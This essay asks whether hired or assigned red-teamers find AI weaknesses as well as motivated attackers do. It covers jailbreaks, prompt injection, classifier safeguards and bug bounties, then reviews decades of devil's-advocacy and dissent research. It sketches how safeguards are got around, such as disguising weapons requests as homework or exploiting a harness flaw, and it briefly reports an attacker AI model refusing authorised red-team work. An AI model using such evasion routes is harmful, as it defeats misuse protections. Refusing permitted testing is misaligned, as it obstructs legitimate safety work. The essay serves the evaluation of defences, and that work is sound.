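# Whether role-played adversaries probe AI systems as effectively as genuinely motivated attackers

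## What separates an assigned adversary from a motivated attacker?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually have people attack a new model before they release it. A developer might pay a few dozen people to spend some weeks trying to get forbidden answers out of the model. If they find little, the developer fixes those problems and releases the model to millions of people. Some of those users will attack it without being asked, out of curiosity or because they want to show off, steal money or hurt someone. The developer is relying on the paid attackers having found roughly what these users will find.

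*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this kind at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic invited 405 people, some of them experienced attackers, to get a guarded prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model gives. This is decent evidence about those participants and questions, but it is less clear how well it applies to a hobbyist with a free month or a criminal group.

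An assigned adversary is a person or AI model told to act as an attacker, whether or not they have their own reasons to attack. A motivated attacker does have such reasons, such as curiosity, status, conviction, money or a wish to do harm. The question of whether an assigned adversary can do the work of a motivated one is older than AI. Organisations have long appointed devil's advocates to criticise proposals they may agree with, hoping they will do it as well as a real opponent would.

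### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A language model learns dangerous information from its training text, so developers try to keep users from getting it. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block harmful requests and answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds identity checks, account bans, reports to the police and daily fixes for known vulnerabilities.

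In Anthropic's design, one classifier screens the user's request. Another scores the answer as the model writes it, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. The developer cannot set the threshold very low, because ordinary users would often get refusals. Anthropic wants Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons ingredients, so attackers can try to disguise a weapons request as homework.

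A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks work for only one question. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so whoever has one has something close to a model without safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a single answer would be of little use to the attackers they are guarding against. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic expected these attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

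Prompt injection works differently. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system then acts against its own user or operator. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas here the user is often the victim. (Usage varies: Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US standards agency NIST, call the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection and use the bare term more widely.)

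Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes red teaming by experts who simulate sophisticated attacks, by members of the public who find failures the experts would not think of, and by software that generates attacks automatically. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 published exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and 190 of them were automated. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a concern that the practice is sometimes more for show than for protection.

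A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a weakness. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that bypasses its classifiers and gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a guarded model, which they may use only for authorised testing.

### A range of motives

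Few attackers are purely assigned or purely self-driven. The table runs roughly from one end to the other.

| Who attacks | What they get out of it | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| AI attackers | Nothing; they follow an instruction or a training signal | Whoever runs them |
| Hired testers | A fixed wage, sometimes with a bonus | The developer or its contractor |
| Bounty hunters | Money for each accepted finding | The developer sets the scope; they decide whether to take part |
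| Hobbyists | Fun, status, a sense of principle | They do |
| Criminals | Profit, or the harm itself | They do |
| State hackers | A salary for the person, intelligence or disruption for the state | The state |

Hired testers know that they are playing a part. *Organization Matters* (2025) quotes an interview with a worker at an outsourcing firm, who described the job as "simulating adversarial hackers". Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why testers might stop where a real hacker would go on. Testers may work for the developer or own shares in it, and so prefer not to hold up a release. They may also get bored. Clymer and colleagues propose giving contractors a bonus on top of the flat wage, keeping them from holding shares, and dropping those who do much worse than their peers. They think bounty hunters already have a proper incentive, because bounty hunters are paid only if they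 succeed.

An AI model assigned to play an attacker can refuse the task, even though it has no financial stake or personal time to protect. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off step-by-step reasoning in their attacker model because it refused to write attacks with reasoning on.

State hackers are hard to place on this range. The individual hacker may be a salaried employee following orders, much like a hired tester, while the organisation has strong reasons to attack and can keep the work going for years. A criminal group that hires help is in a similar position. So a wage alone probably does not make an attack half-hearted. The employer's response to a first month without results may matter more.

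### Five things that vary along with motive

Hobbyists and criminals have different motives from hired testers, but they also tend to differ in skill, hours, number of people, access to the system and permitted methods. Any of these differences can change what an attacker finds.

Developers can hire for skill. Clymer and colleagues want contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, so that they outperform the novices the safeguards are meant to stop. (A novice, by their definition, has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.) But a state's best hackers could easily be more skilled than the contractors.

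Testers have less time than outside attackers. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, while an outsider can keep trying for as long as the model is in use. The number of people probing the model rises even more sharply on the day of release. Clymer and colleagues point out that these newcomers need not be dangerous themselves, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak for fun and posts it has done the hard part for someone who is dangerous.

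Testers often have better access than real attackers. In the test that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer tells testers when their accounts would have been banned, instead of banning them, and adds the time they would have lost to their score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the red team extra advantages on the grounds that a bad actor might put in much more effort. The extra access in effect substitutes for hours the testers don't spend, but nobody knows how much access makes up for a given number of hours.

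A motivated attacker can use illegal methods that a contractor cannot, such as stolen accounts or forged identity papers. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate how much these methods add, which is sensible but means that this part of the test relies on judgement while the rest is measured.

A difference in total hours can easily be mistaken for an effect of motive. Suppose a model has one serious weakness, and anyone who attacks it, for whatever reason, has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding that weakness in any given hour. Ten contractors who work 80 hours each have about a 33% chance of finding it between them. After release, 5,000 hobbyists spend four hours each on the model, for a total of 20,000 hours, and the chance that at least one of them finds the weakness is above 99.99%. The hobbyists might seem to have succeeded because they cared more, but in this example their advantage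 comes entirely from the extra hours. Even if they were half as effective per hour as the contractors, their chance would still be over 99%.

People who want something badly tend to keep at it, so some of the extra hours that motivated attackers spend are an effect of motive. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know whether motivated attackers achieve more in total, including through persistence. Whether motivation also makes each hour of work more productive is a separate question, which matters if the developer is considering replacing its testers with more passionate ones for the same number of hours.

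### Four measures of effectiveness

Even with all of that held equal, one group of attackers can look better or worse than another depending on what the tester counts.

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that get the forbidden result. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers cut this rate from 86% to 4.4%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things, and that in published work they often do not. Studies differ in the requests they try, in who or what judges whether an answer is harmful, and in whether they count one try or the best of many. The last choice alone can outweigh the other differences. An attack that works on one try in twenty has a success rate of 5% if each try is counted separately, but about 92% if the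 tester allows fifty tries and counts the attack as successful when any of them works.

Coverage is the share of a system's real weaknesses that a group of testers finds. It is the closest of the four to what a developer wants to know before release, but the hardest to measure, because nobody has a full list of the weaknesses. It also depends heavily on where testers look. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks with varying instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. They conclude that finding few harms in an area can reflect the instructions as well as the model.

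Something similar happened in the Anthropic test, where one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause turned out to be a fault in the surrounding software, which let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged it. The test was about classifiers, but a criminal would not have cared whether the flaw was in the classifier or the software around it. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) accordingly treats red teaming as imitating real attacks on whole systems.

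Severity measures how much harm a finding makes possible. In a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score combines how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw would have counted as severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

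The fourth ingredient is how easy a technique is to obtain. A technique that is already public gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get none. A hobbyist who posts a jailbreak online can therefore score higher than a tester who found the identical jailbreak and reported it privately. This is reasonable if the score measures danger, but unfair to the tester if it is used to compare skill at finding jailbreaks.

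Effort per finding is the time or money attackers spend for each weakness they find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's expert testers, who "pose as attackers", broke the earlier model in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed over seven hours and a new method to break the later one. Progress since then has been uneven. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

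FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes its tests in full, reports costs of about $58 for one model and $278 for another. For two other models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These costs are for FAR.AI's own toolkit of common attacks, so someone with a better idea might pay less.

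The four measures can easily rank teams differently. If one team finds a single weak spot in an afternoon and exploits it for the rest of the week, it will have a higher success rate and a lower effort per finding than a team that spends the week on five obscure weaknesses, one of them a universal jailbreak. But the second team will have told the developer far more.

Clymer and colleagues favour measuring effort because motive can then be accounted for separately. Suppose someone planning an attack needs 60 answers from a model and can use three a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If testers needed 40 days of work to get 60 such requests past the safeguards, those 40 days are added to the attacker's time, making 60 in total. Experts separately estimate how long people with such plans keep going before they give up, so the testers do not need to share the attacker's motive. But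 the method assumes that testers achieve at least as much in an hour as the attacker would. Clymer and colleagues support that assumption by pointing to the testers' credentials, pay and resources, and they claim it holds only for novice attackers.

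## Does assigning someone to argue the other side improve decisions?

Management researchers have studied assigned opposition since the late 1960s, mostly in groups planning a company's strategy. They concentrated on two methods, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a full counter-proposal on opposite assumptions, and the group debates it against the original proposal.

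### How the two methods work

Suppose a company that makes bicycle locks has one factory running at capacity, and eight managers have to recommend whether to build another. *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches* (Tung and Quaddus, 2001) describes a typical way of running dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. Both methods begin by splitting the group in two.

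In devil's advocacy, four of the managers write a plan and list its assumptions. They might recommend building the factory, assuming that sales will keep growing by 10% a year, that the main rival won't cut its prices, and that the factory will open within 18 months. The other four join only once the plan is finished. Their job is to find faults in it, and they don't have to propose an alternative. They might point out that most of last year's growth came from a single retailer, or that the company's last building project ran a year late. The planners then revise the plan where they think the critics are right, perhaps proposing a smaller factory that the company can extend later. The two groups repeat this until both accept the plan.

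In dialectical inquiry, the opposing side proposes its own plan. The planners write the same plan as before, but the other four managers start from opposite assumptions: sales will flatten, the rival will cut prices, and the factory will open late. They have to work out what the company should do if all that is true. They might recommend paying a contractor for the extra production and spending the building money on a better lock. The two sides hold a long debate, each defending its own plan. Afterwards, all eight managers agree on one set of assumptions and one strategy. If they believe the sales forecast but not the building schedule, they might use the contractor for two years and build later, which neither side had proposed.

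Researchers usually compare these methods with one of two alternatives. In the consensus approach, the group looks for a solution everyone can accept. In the expert approach, participants get a single recommended plan and nobody argues against it.

### Mason's field study and the dispute that followed

The comparison between critiques and counter-plans goes back to Mason's *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). Mason wanted a planning method that would expose the assumptions under a plan and also suggest better ones. A critique can expose assumptions without suggesting better ones, which is the argument for a counter-plan.

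Mason tried the idea at a company called RMK Abrasives, according to Simko's *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (1992). Two camps of top executives there already held nearly opposite views of how to run the business, and had no time to test their assumptions before the decision was due. Mason presented both cases to them and showed that every one of the company's operating figures could support either plan, so the executives disagreed about assumptions rather than data. They then wrote a new plan.

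Mason's study at RMK launched dialectical inquiry, but he didn't have to assign anyone to disagree because the executives already did. Many later experiments gave the opposing case to students who had no stake in it. His study is therefore evidence about organising a real disagreement, and provides little evidence on whether an assigned one would have worked as well.

It also had no comparison group. In *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978) objected that although people in the field studies had generally liked the method, nobody had shown that it led to better plans. Simko describes two related experiments by Cosier's group. In one, 84 MBA students made predictions using advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. They rated the conflicting advice as more helpful, but their predictions were no more accurate. This is a good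 reason not to rely on executives' favourable reactions as evidence that the method works.

In the other experiment, 108 business undergraduates ran a simulated shop for eight rounds, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After two rounds, some received a plan and a counter-plan, some a plan and a critique, some a single expert plan, and the rest nothing. The researchers measured profit in three different markets. Students with the critique earned more than those with the counter-plan or the expert plan in all three, and more than those without help in two.

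Profit is a better measure than most in this literature because nobody has to judge whether a plan looks good. But the students in the "dialectical" condition only read two documents and never debated. There was also no debate in a study by Cosier and Aplin (1980), who mailed a case to planners at the charity United Way of America, each of whom worked alone. Judges gave the most consistently low ratings to the plans written after a counter-plan and found them too cautious.

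Cosier defended controlled experiments in 1981 by suggesting that medicine would have made little progress if it had dismissed every study without real subjects in real settings. Ian Mitroff, who had developed dialectical inquiry further with Mason, wrote in 1982 that it was "above all, a learning process", in which people with a real interest in the outcome invent options that nobody had at the start. On this view, a test that gives naive students two ready-made plans leaves out most of what the method is meant to do.

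Both had a point, and a later experiment by Charles Schwenk, Cosier's collaborator, helps show that they were addressing different questions. In Schwenk (1982), students given a critique, with or without a counter-plan, did better than students given only a counter-plan, so the critique seems to account for most of the benefit. However, the management researchers Chanin and Shapiro pointed out that Cosier and Schwenk had left criticism out of their version of dialectical inquiry, whereas a live debate would be full of it. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that reading a critique helps more than reading an alternative plan, but not that devil's advocacy beats dialectical inquiry when people actually argue. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also reported signs that the order in which people received the material could affect the results.

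One plausible reason a critique helps is that it reduces the influence of the original proposal. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), participants advised a company described in a case. A written critique (devil's advocacy) reduced the influence of an expert's report on their final recommendations, but a written counter-plan (dialectical inquiry) did not. People who read the critique also thought of more overall strategies than those who read the counter-plan or the expert plan, but they came up with fewer options for the company's individual functions than people who got no help.

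### When groups really debate

David Schweiger and William Sandberg ran the experiments that best answer Mitroff's complaint, because their participants debated in groups. In the first, run with James Ragan (1986), groups of MBA students analysed a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. Judges who taught or researched management then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Simko reports that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both beat consensus on both measures, and that dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions.

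Members of the consensus groups, though, reported more satisfaction, accepted the group's decision more readily, and were keener to keep working together. This matters for a company because the managers who lose an argument about a new factory may have to build it. *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)* (Roberto, 2001), which describes a classroom version of the methods, recommends structured conflict for ambiguous problems and consensus for routine decisions, where speed and commitment matter more.

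In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning, rather than students analysing a case. Groups using either conflict method again made significantly better decisions than consensus groups. Their members also reported rethinking their own assumptions and recommendations more, but accepting the group's decision less. This time, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry did not differ.

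The managers used their method more than once. With practice, groups using any of the three methods made better decisions faster, and people reacted more favourably to the process. A one-off experiment may therefore understate what assigned critics can do and overstate how much people resent them.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, asked where the improvement came from. They compared each group's recommendations and assumptions with those of its individual members. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups did better than their average member and, according to Simko, even better than their best one. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average member. If that is right, assigned opposition partly helps a group use what its members already know, and consensus was a fairly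 weak baseline.

The loss in satisfaction is less certain than the gain in decision quality. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game instead of the written case, and found that people were more satisfied with both conflict methods than with consensus. They write that participants found dialectical inquiry exhilarating. The experiment was small, with four student groups and two groups of managers for each method. They also measured planning by how much groups spent on plant and research, and higher spending isn't always wiser. But arguing may well be more enjoyable in a game with several rounds than over a single written case.

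Simko later tested a variation of dialectical inquiry called dialectical exchange, in which the two subgroups swap plans before the debate and each argues for the plan the other wrote. In experiments with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, it performed about as well as the ordinary version, and participants felt significantly less conflict. However, the ordinary version also assigns people their starting assumptions, so the experiments compared two kinds of assigned advocacy.

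### How well the results hold up

By the late 1980s there were enough experiments to pool. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, combined their results to try to settle the dispute, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. Schwenk published another meta-analysis in 1990. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, summarized the research so far as showing that both methods improve on the expert approach. Pooling experiments in which people read documents alone gives a more precise average, but doesn't provide evidence about live debate.

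Valacich and Schwenk tested groups, some meeting in person and some working through computers. Groups that used devil's advocacy considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or an expert plan. The computer groups considered more solutions than the face-to-face groups and were more satisfied with the process, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree.

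Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task after sorting people by cognitive complexity, roughly how many sides of a problem a person sees and how well they connect them. Devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry groups, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to write a plan. Devil's advocacy groups whose members all scored low on complexity made worse recommendations and participated less equally than the other groups. So the quality of the people matters as well as the role, and being told to look for flaws probably won't help a critic who can't see them.

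The type of task matters too. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 study by Murrell and colleagues in which devil's advocacy helped on tasks where one member's good answer is enough for the group. It did harm on tasks where members' contributions add up, and made no difference on tasks where the group can do only as well as its weakest member.

Some experiments found no benefit. *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies and Their Effects* (2002) put 72 undergraduates into twelve groups and found no significant difference between either method and unstructured consensus in decision quality, conflict or commitment. But with twelve groups split among three conditions, it could have detected only a very large effect. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, Fjermestad (2005) found that online groups using dialectical inquiry made no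 better decisions than those using a constructive form of consensus. This null result is more of a problem for the method because the consensus groups also followed a procedure, so some of the benefit in other studies may come from having any structure at all.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* best answers the worry that judges simply like plans that look well argued. In a hidden-profile task, group members find the best option only if they share the information spread among them. Groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that talked freely, though with more personal friction. Intelligence analysts have used devil's advocacy for years, and Coulthart's review of research on analytic techniques found moderate to strong evidence that it works.

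I would put the overall case for assigned opposition at fairly strong, and the case for either method over the other at weak.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since Mason's and finds that case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while experiments support devil's advocacy. This may be partly because the managers in field studies, like the executives at RMK, often had real disagreements, and a debate between two full plans let them express those. Students with no views of their own may get more from a list of a plan's faults.

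### What the comparisons leave out

Nearly all of these experiments compare assigned opposition with very little opposition. In the expert condition nobody argues against the plan, and in the consensus condition people look for common ground. A devil's advocate may work better than either and still be less effective than a colleague who thinks the plan is a mistake.

Besides adding disagreement, the conflict methods split the group, make people write down their assumptions, and require at least one revision or a second plan. A group might benefit from these steps even if its critics were half-hearted. To find out how much the critics' own beliefs add, researchers have to compare people who were told to object with people who really disagree, on the same task. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey did this with 201 employees and managers and found that real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy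 to prevent a one-sided search for information.

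## Does an assigned devil's advocate match a genuine dissenter?

In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, published two experiments that compared a sincere dissenter with an assigned devil's advocate who raised the same objections. The devil's advocate did worse in both. Nemeth had already doubted devil's advocacy for years.

### The same words from a believer and a role-player

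Nemeth ran one of the experiments with Connell, Rogers and Brown, and describes it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000. The researchers knew from a pretest that people would favour a low award, and everyone took a position below $150,000.

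The participants thought they were reading one another's arguments, but the researchers had written all of them in advance. Each participant saw two of the others agree with the low award. In some groups the third agreed too, while in others the third argued for a high award, either as a real opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

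Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts, separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and recorded whether the thoughts defended the person's position or considered both sides. People who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most ideas of their own and considered both sides fairly. People who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting the award they already favoured.

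Psychologists call it bolstering when someone responds to an objection by collecting more reasons for their original belief. For example, a person who is bolstering and hears that an injury victim will be in pain for years looks for signs that the victim is exaggerating instead of asking whether the compensation award is too low.

In the comparison Nemeth reports, people thought more one-sidedly after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing a sincere dissenter, even though the method is meant to get people to consider the other side. Nemeth suggests that it does the reverse of what its users want. Supporting that claim would require comparing the advocate's listeners with the unanimous groups, to see whether the advocate left people more stubborn than no opposition would have. We also can't tell whether people with more balanced thoughts would have settled on a better figure, because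 an injury award has no correct answer.

In the other experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) looked at solutions as well as thinking. They also tested whether it would help to tell people what the devil's advocate really thinks, since people may discount the advocate because they don't know.

Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. The dissenter worked for the researchers and typed the same scripted comments in every group. In one condition, the dissenter simply held the opposing view. In the other three, the experimenter asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know the dissenter's own opinion, knew it contradicted the script, or knew it agreed. Afterward, participants listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated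 their quality.

Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. It made no measurable difference whether the group knew the advocate's opinion, or what that opinion was. The advocate whose opinion agreed with the script is the most interesting case. This person believed the argument, the group knew it, and the words were the same as the sincere dissenter's. The experimenter's request was the only thing that differed, and it was enough to remove the benefit. (A failure to find differences among the three kinds of advocate doesn't prove that they are equal, though. The believing advocate could have a modest advantage that the experiment was too small to detect.)

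Nemeth's point about courage fits this result better than Nemeth's point about belief. Someone who disagrees with three colleagues without being asked is taking a risk, so the colleagues may infer that the person has a good reason. An advocate who was asked to disagree doesn't take that risk, even if they believe what they are saying. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth attributes the effect to meeting someone who believes something very different, and doubts that the information in the arguments matters much. But the advocate who agreed with the script also believed something very different, so this explanation fits less well.

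Participants may instead have taken the experimenter's request as a sign that the objections were an exercise, and so naturally defended their position. If so, the damage comes from how a leader introduces the critic, and a manager who visibly takes the advocate seriously could avoid some of it. Neither experiment shows which explanation is correct.

Nemeth's team scripted the objections, which gave them a clean test of how listeners react to a role but left out the other half of a critic's job, thinking of the objections. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people who played devil's advocate struggled to argue points they didn't believe, and came up with superficial or unpersuasive counterarguments. The scripts therefore helped the assigned critic by supplying a believer's arguments. But the test was also harsh on that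 critic, because it measured whether the objections stirred listeners to original thought. That matters less to a planner who only wants a list of flaws, and a computer under attack doesn't judge whether the attacker is sincere.

### When group members argue for themselves

In two later experiments, people argued in their own words instead of following scripts. In both, researchers first asked participants which option they preferred, then formed some groups of three whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate and some did not, so the researchers could see the effects of real disagreement and the assigned role, separately and together.

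Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, used this design to study how groups look for information. Suppose three managers are inclined to lease delivery vans rather than buy them, and can read any of ten reports, half of which favour leasing. If they choose four that favour leasing and one that doesn't, they will probably end up more certain than the evidence justifies. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this kind of one-sided search, and the researchers identified confidence as an important part of the reason. It makes sense that members of a divided group would feel less sure of themselves and so have more reason to read the other side.

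This is probably the best direct comparison of the two kinds of dissent, because the participants were employees and managers from companies and public bodies, they talked to each other, and both kinds of dissent were tested on the same task. The experiment was not large, though. Its 201 participants formed 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations if the researchers divided them evenly. The result also concerns how groups searched for information before deciding, and a group can read both sides and still choose badly.

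Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation of commitment, which is the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put more into it. For example, managers who have spent most of their research budget on a battery that keeps failing its tests might believe after each failure that one more round of funding will fix it. In the experiment, participants said how they would divide money between two alternatives, joined a group whose members agreed or disagreed about this, and then made several decisions together. In some groups, one of the three members played devil's advocate.

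Escalation fell in groups that had real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate, but the role did not help groups whose members agreed. This counts against the view that a devil's advocate is a good substitute for real dissent. It also counts against the view that the role is merely a poor imitation, because then it should have added nothing to groups that already had real dissent.

One possible explanation is that a real dissenter who has lost the argument twice tends to stop making it, while the procedure guarantees that somebody raises the objection again in the next round. In a unanimous group the objection is also raised, but nobody is inclined to take it up. Greitemeyer and colleagues also discuss whether escalating was rational. A losing project is sometimes still the best use of the next dollar, so less escalation isn't always an improvement.

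### What real disagreement does to a discussion

Dissenters might be useful only because they know things that others don't. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement helps even when the dissenter has no such advantage. It used a hidden-profile task, in which group members have to pool what they know.

Students in groups of three had to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. The researchers divided this information so that each student's share was misleading. For each weaker candidate, a student saw all four good points but only two of the six bad ones. For the best candidate, a student saw all three bad points but only three of the seven good ones. To choose correctly, the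 students had to learn from each other that the candidates they liked had more faults than they had thought, and that the one they had passed over had more strengths.

Every student memorised the information and named a favourite, and the researchers used these favourites to form the groups. For comparison, some groups received all the information at the start. The table shows how many of the 135 groups chose the right pilot.

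| The group before its discussion | Groups | Chose the right pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| Divided information, same wrong favourite | 28 | 7% |
| Divided information, different favourites, all wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Divided information, different favourites, one right | 42 | 62% |

The groups with divided information all started with the same facts, split in the same way, so the groups that disagreed did better without knowing any more at the outset. They talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available information rather than 54%. In one unanimous group, the members told each other their favourites, found that they matched, and finished without exchanging any information. Outside the laboratory, a dissenter often has different information, which should make the disagreement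 even more valuable.

The evidence that groups benefit from having different favourites, even when all are wrong, is weaker than the table makes it look. Unanimous groups chose correctly 2 times out of 28, against 12 out of 46 for groups with different wrong favourites, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). If one more unanimous group had picked the right pilot, the p-value would have been about 0.11. The jump from 26% to 62% is much stronger statistically, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign students to prefer the right pilot. The students who did prefer him had no better information than the rest, but they may have been better judges of it.

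None of these groups had a devil's advocate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement an assigned critic could have produced. But much of the benefit in groups whose members were all wrong came from longer, less one-sided discussion, which an assigned critic could plausibly bring about. That would fit the success of devil's advocacy in *Uncovering hidden profiles*.

The larger gain came from having someone who actually favoured the right pilot. An organiser can tell a group member to attack the group's favourite, but would have to guess which of the other three candidates deserves support. A genuine dissenter has already picked one, and though the pick may well be wrong, the dissenter had some reason for it.

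### How much weight the experiments can bear

Few researchers, if any, seem to have directly repeated either of Nemeth's experiments. The experiments on information search and escalation tested a similar question with different tasks and measures, so they offer some support, but Schulz-Hardt and Frey worked on both. The direct comparisons between assigned and genuine dissent therefore come mostly from two groups of researchers. This isn't a reason to disbelieve the results, but independent replications would be very useful.

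Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also raise a weakness of Nemeth's method in their 2006 paper. They warn that results may not carry over between meeting a dissenting view as an individual and arguing about it in a group. In Nemeth's experiments the messages on the screen followed a script, so a participant could not really argue with the dissenter, draw out a better version of the objection, or change the dissenter's mind. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also ask whether more creative solutions are necessarily better.

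The pilot experiment used students, but the experiment on information search used people with jobs in organisations, and real disagreement was more effective than an assigned devil's advocate there too. The common complaint that psychologists only study students therefore applies less to this research than usual.

Genuine disagreement doesn't always help, either. In Stasser and Titus's original hidden-profile experiment (1985), groups meant to contain two rival camps found the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reasonably explain this result by noting that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving people conflicting information, and at most 15 of the 57 groups ended up with the planned pattern of opinions. The experiment is therefore a weak test of disagreement, but it is still some evidence against the idea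 that any conflict helps.

A 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and others also suggests that a lone dissenter may help little. Groups with one dissenter chose correctly only 5% of the time, and unanimous groups never did. When all three members favoured different options, groups chose correctly half the time, but there were only three options, so one member was bound to favour the correct one.

More recently, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues ran an experiment with four conditions and 12 four-student groups in each (*Group-level integrative complexity*). Disagreement helped the groups distinguish more perspectives on a problem, and recapitulating the discussion step by step helped them connect those perspectives. As in the escalation result, a formal procedure contributed something that disagreement alone did not.

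Reviewers have tended to side with Nemeth. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* concludes from the research that natural dissent is more effective than contrived dissent, and that groups benefit more from dissent in a climate that accepts it. Nemeth's own overview, *Minority Influence Theory*, argues that dissenters stimulate better thinking even when they are wrong, and the pilot experiment modestly supports this. The review chapter *Dissent as a facilitator* is more guarded. It suggests that minority dissent is especially useful for creativity and performance, but concludes that the subject needs more research. Because so few experiments compare the two kinds of dissent directly, agreement among reviewers adds little to the evidence from those experiments.

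A genuine dissenter probably gets people to think and search more openly than a typical devil's advocate does. It is much less certain whether groups with a genuine dissenter make better final decisions, or how large the difference is. None of the four experiments that compared the two scored a group's decision against a known right answer.

### The case for appointing a critic anyway

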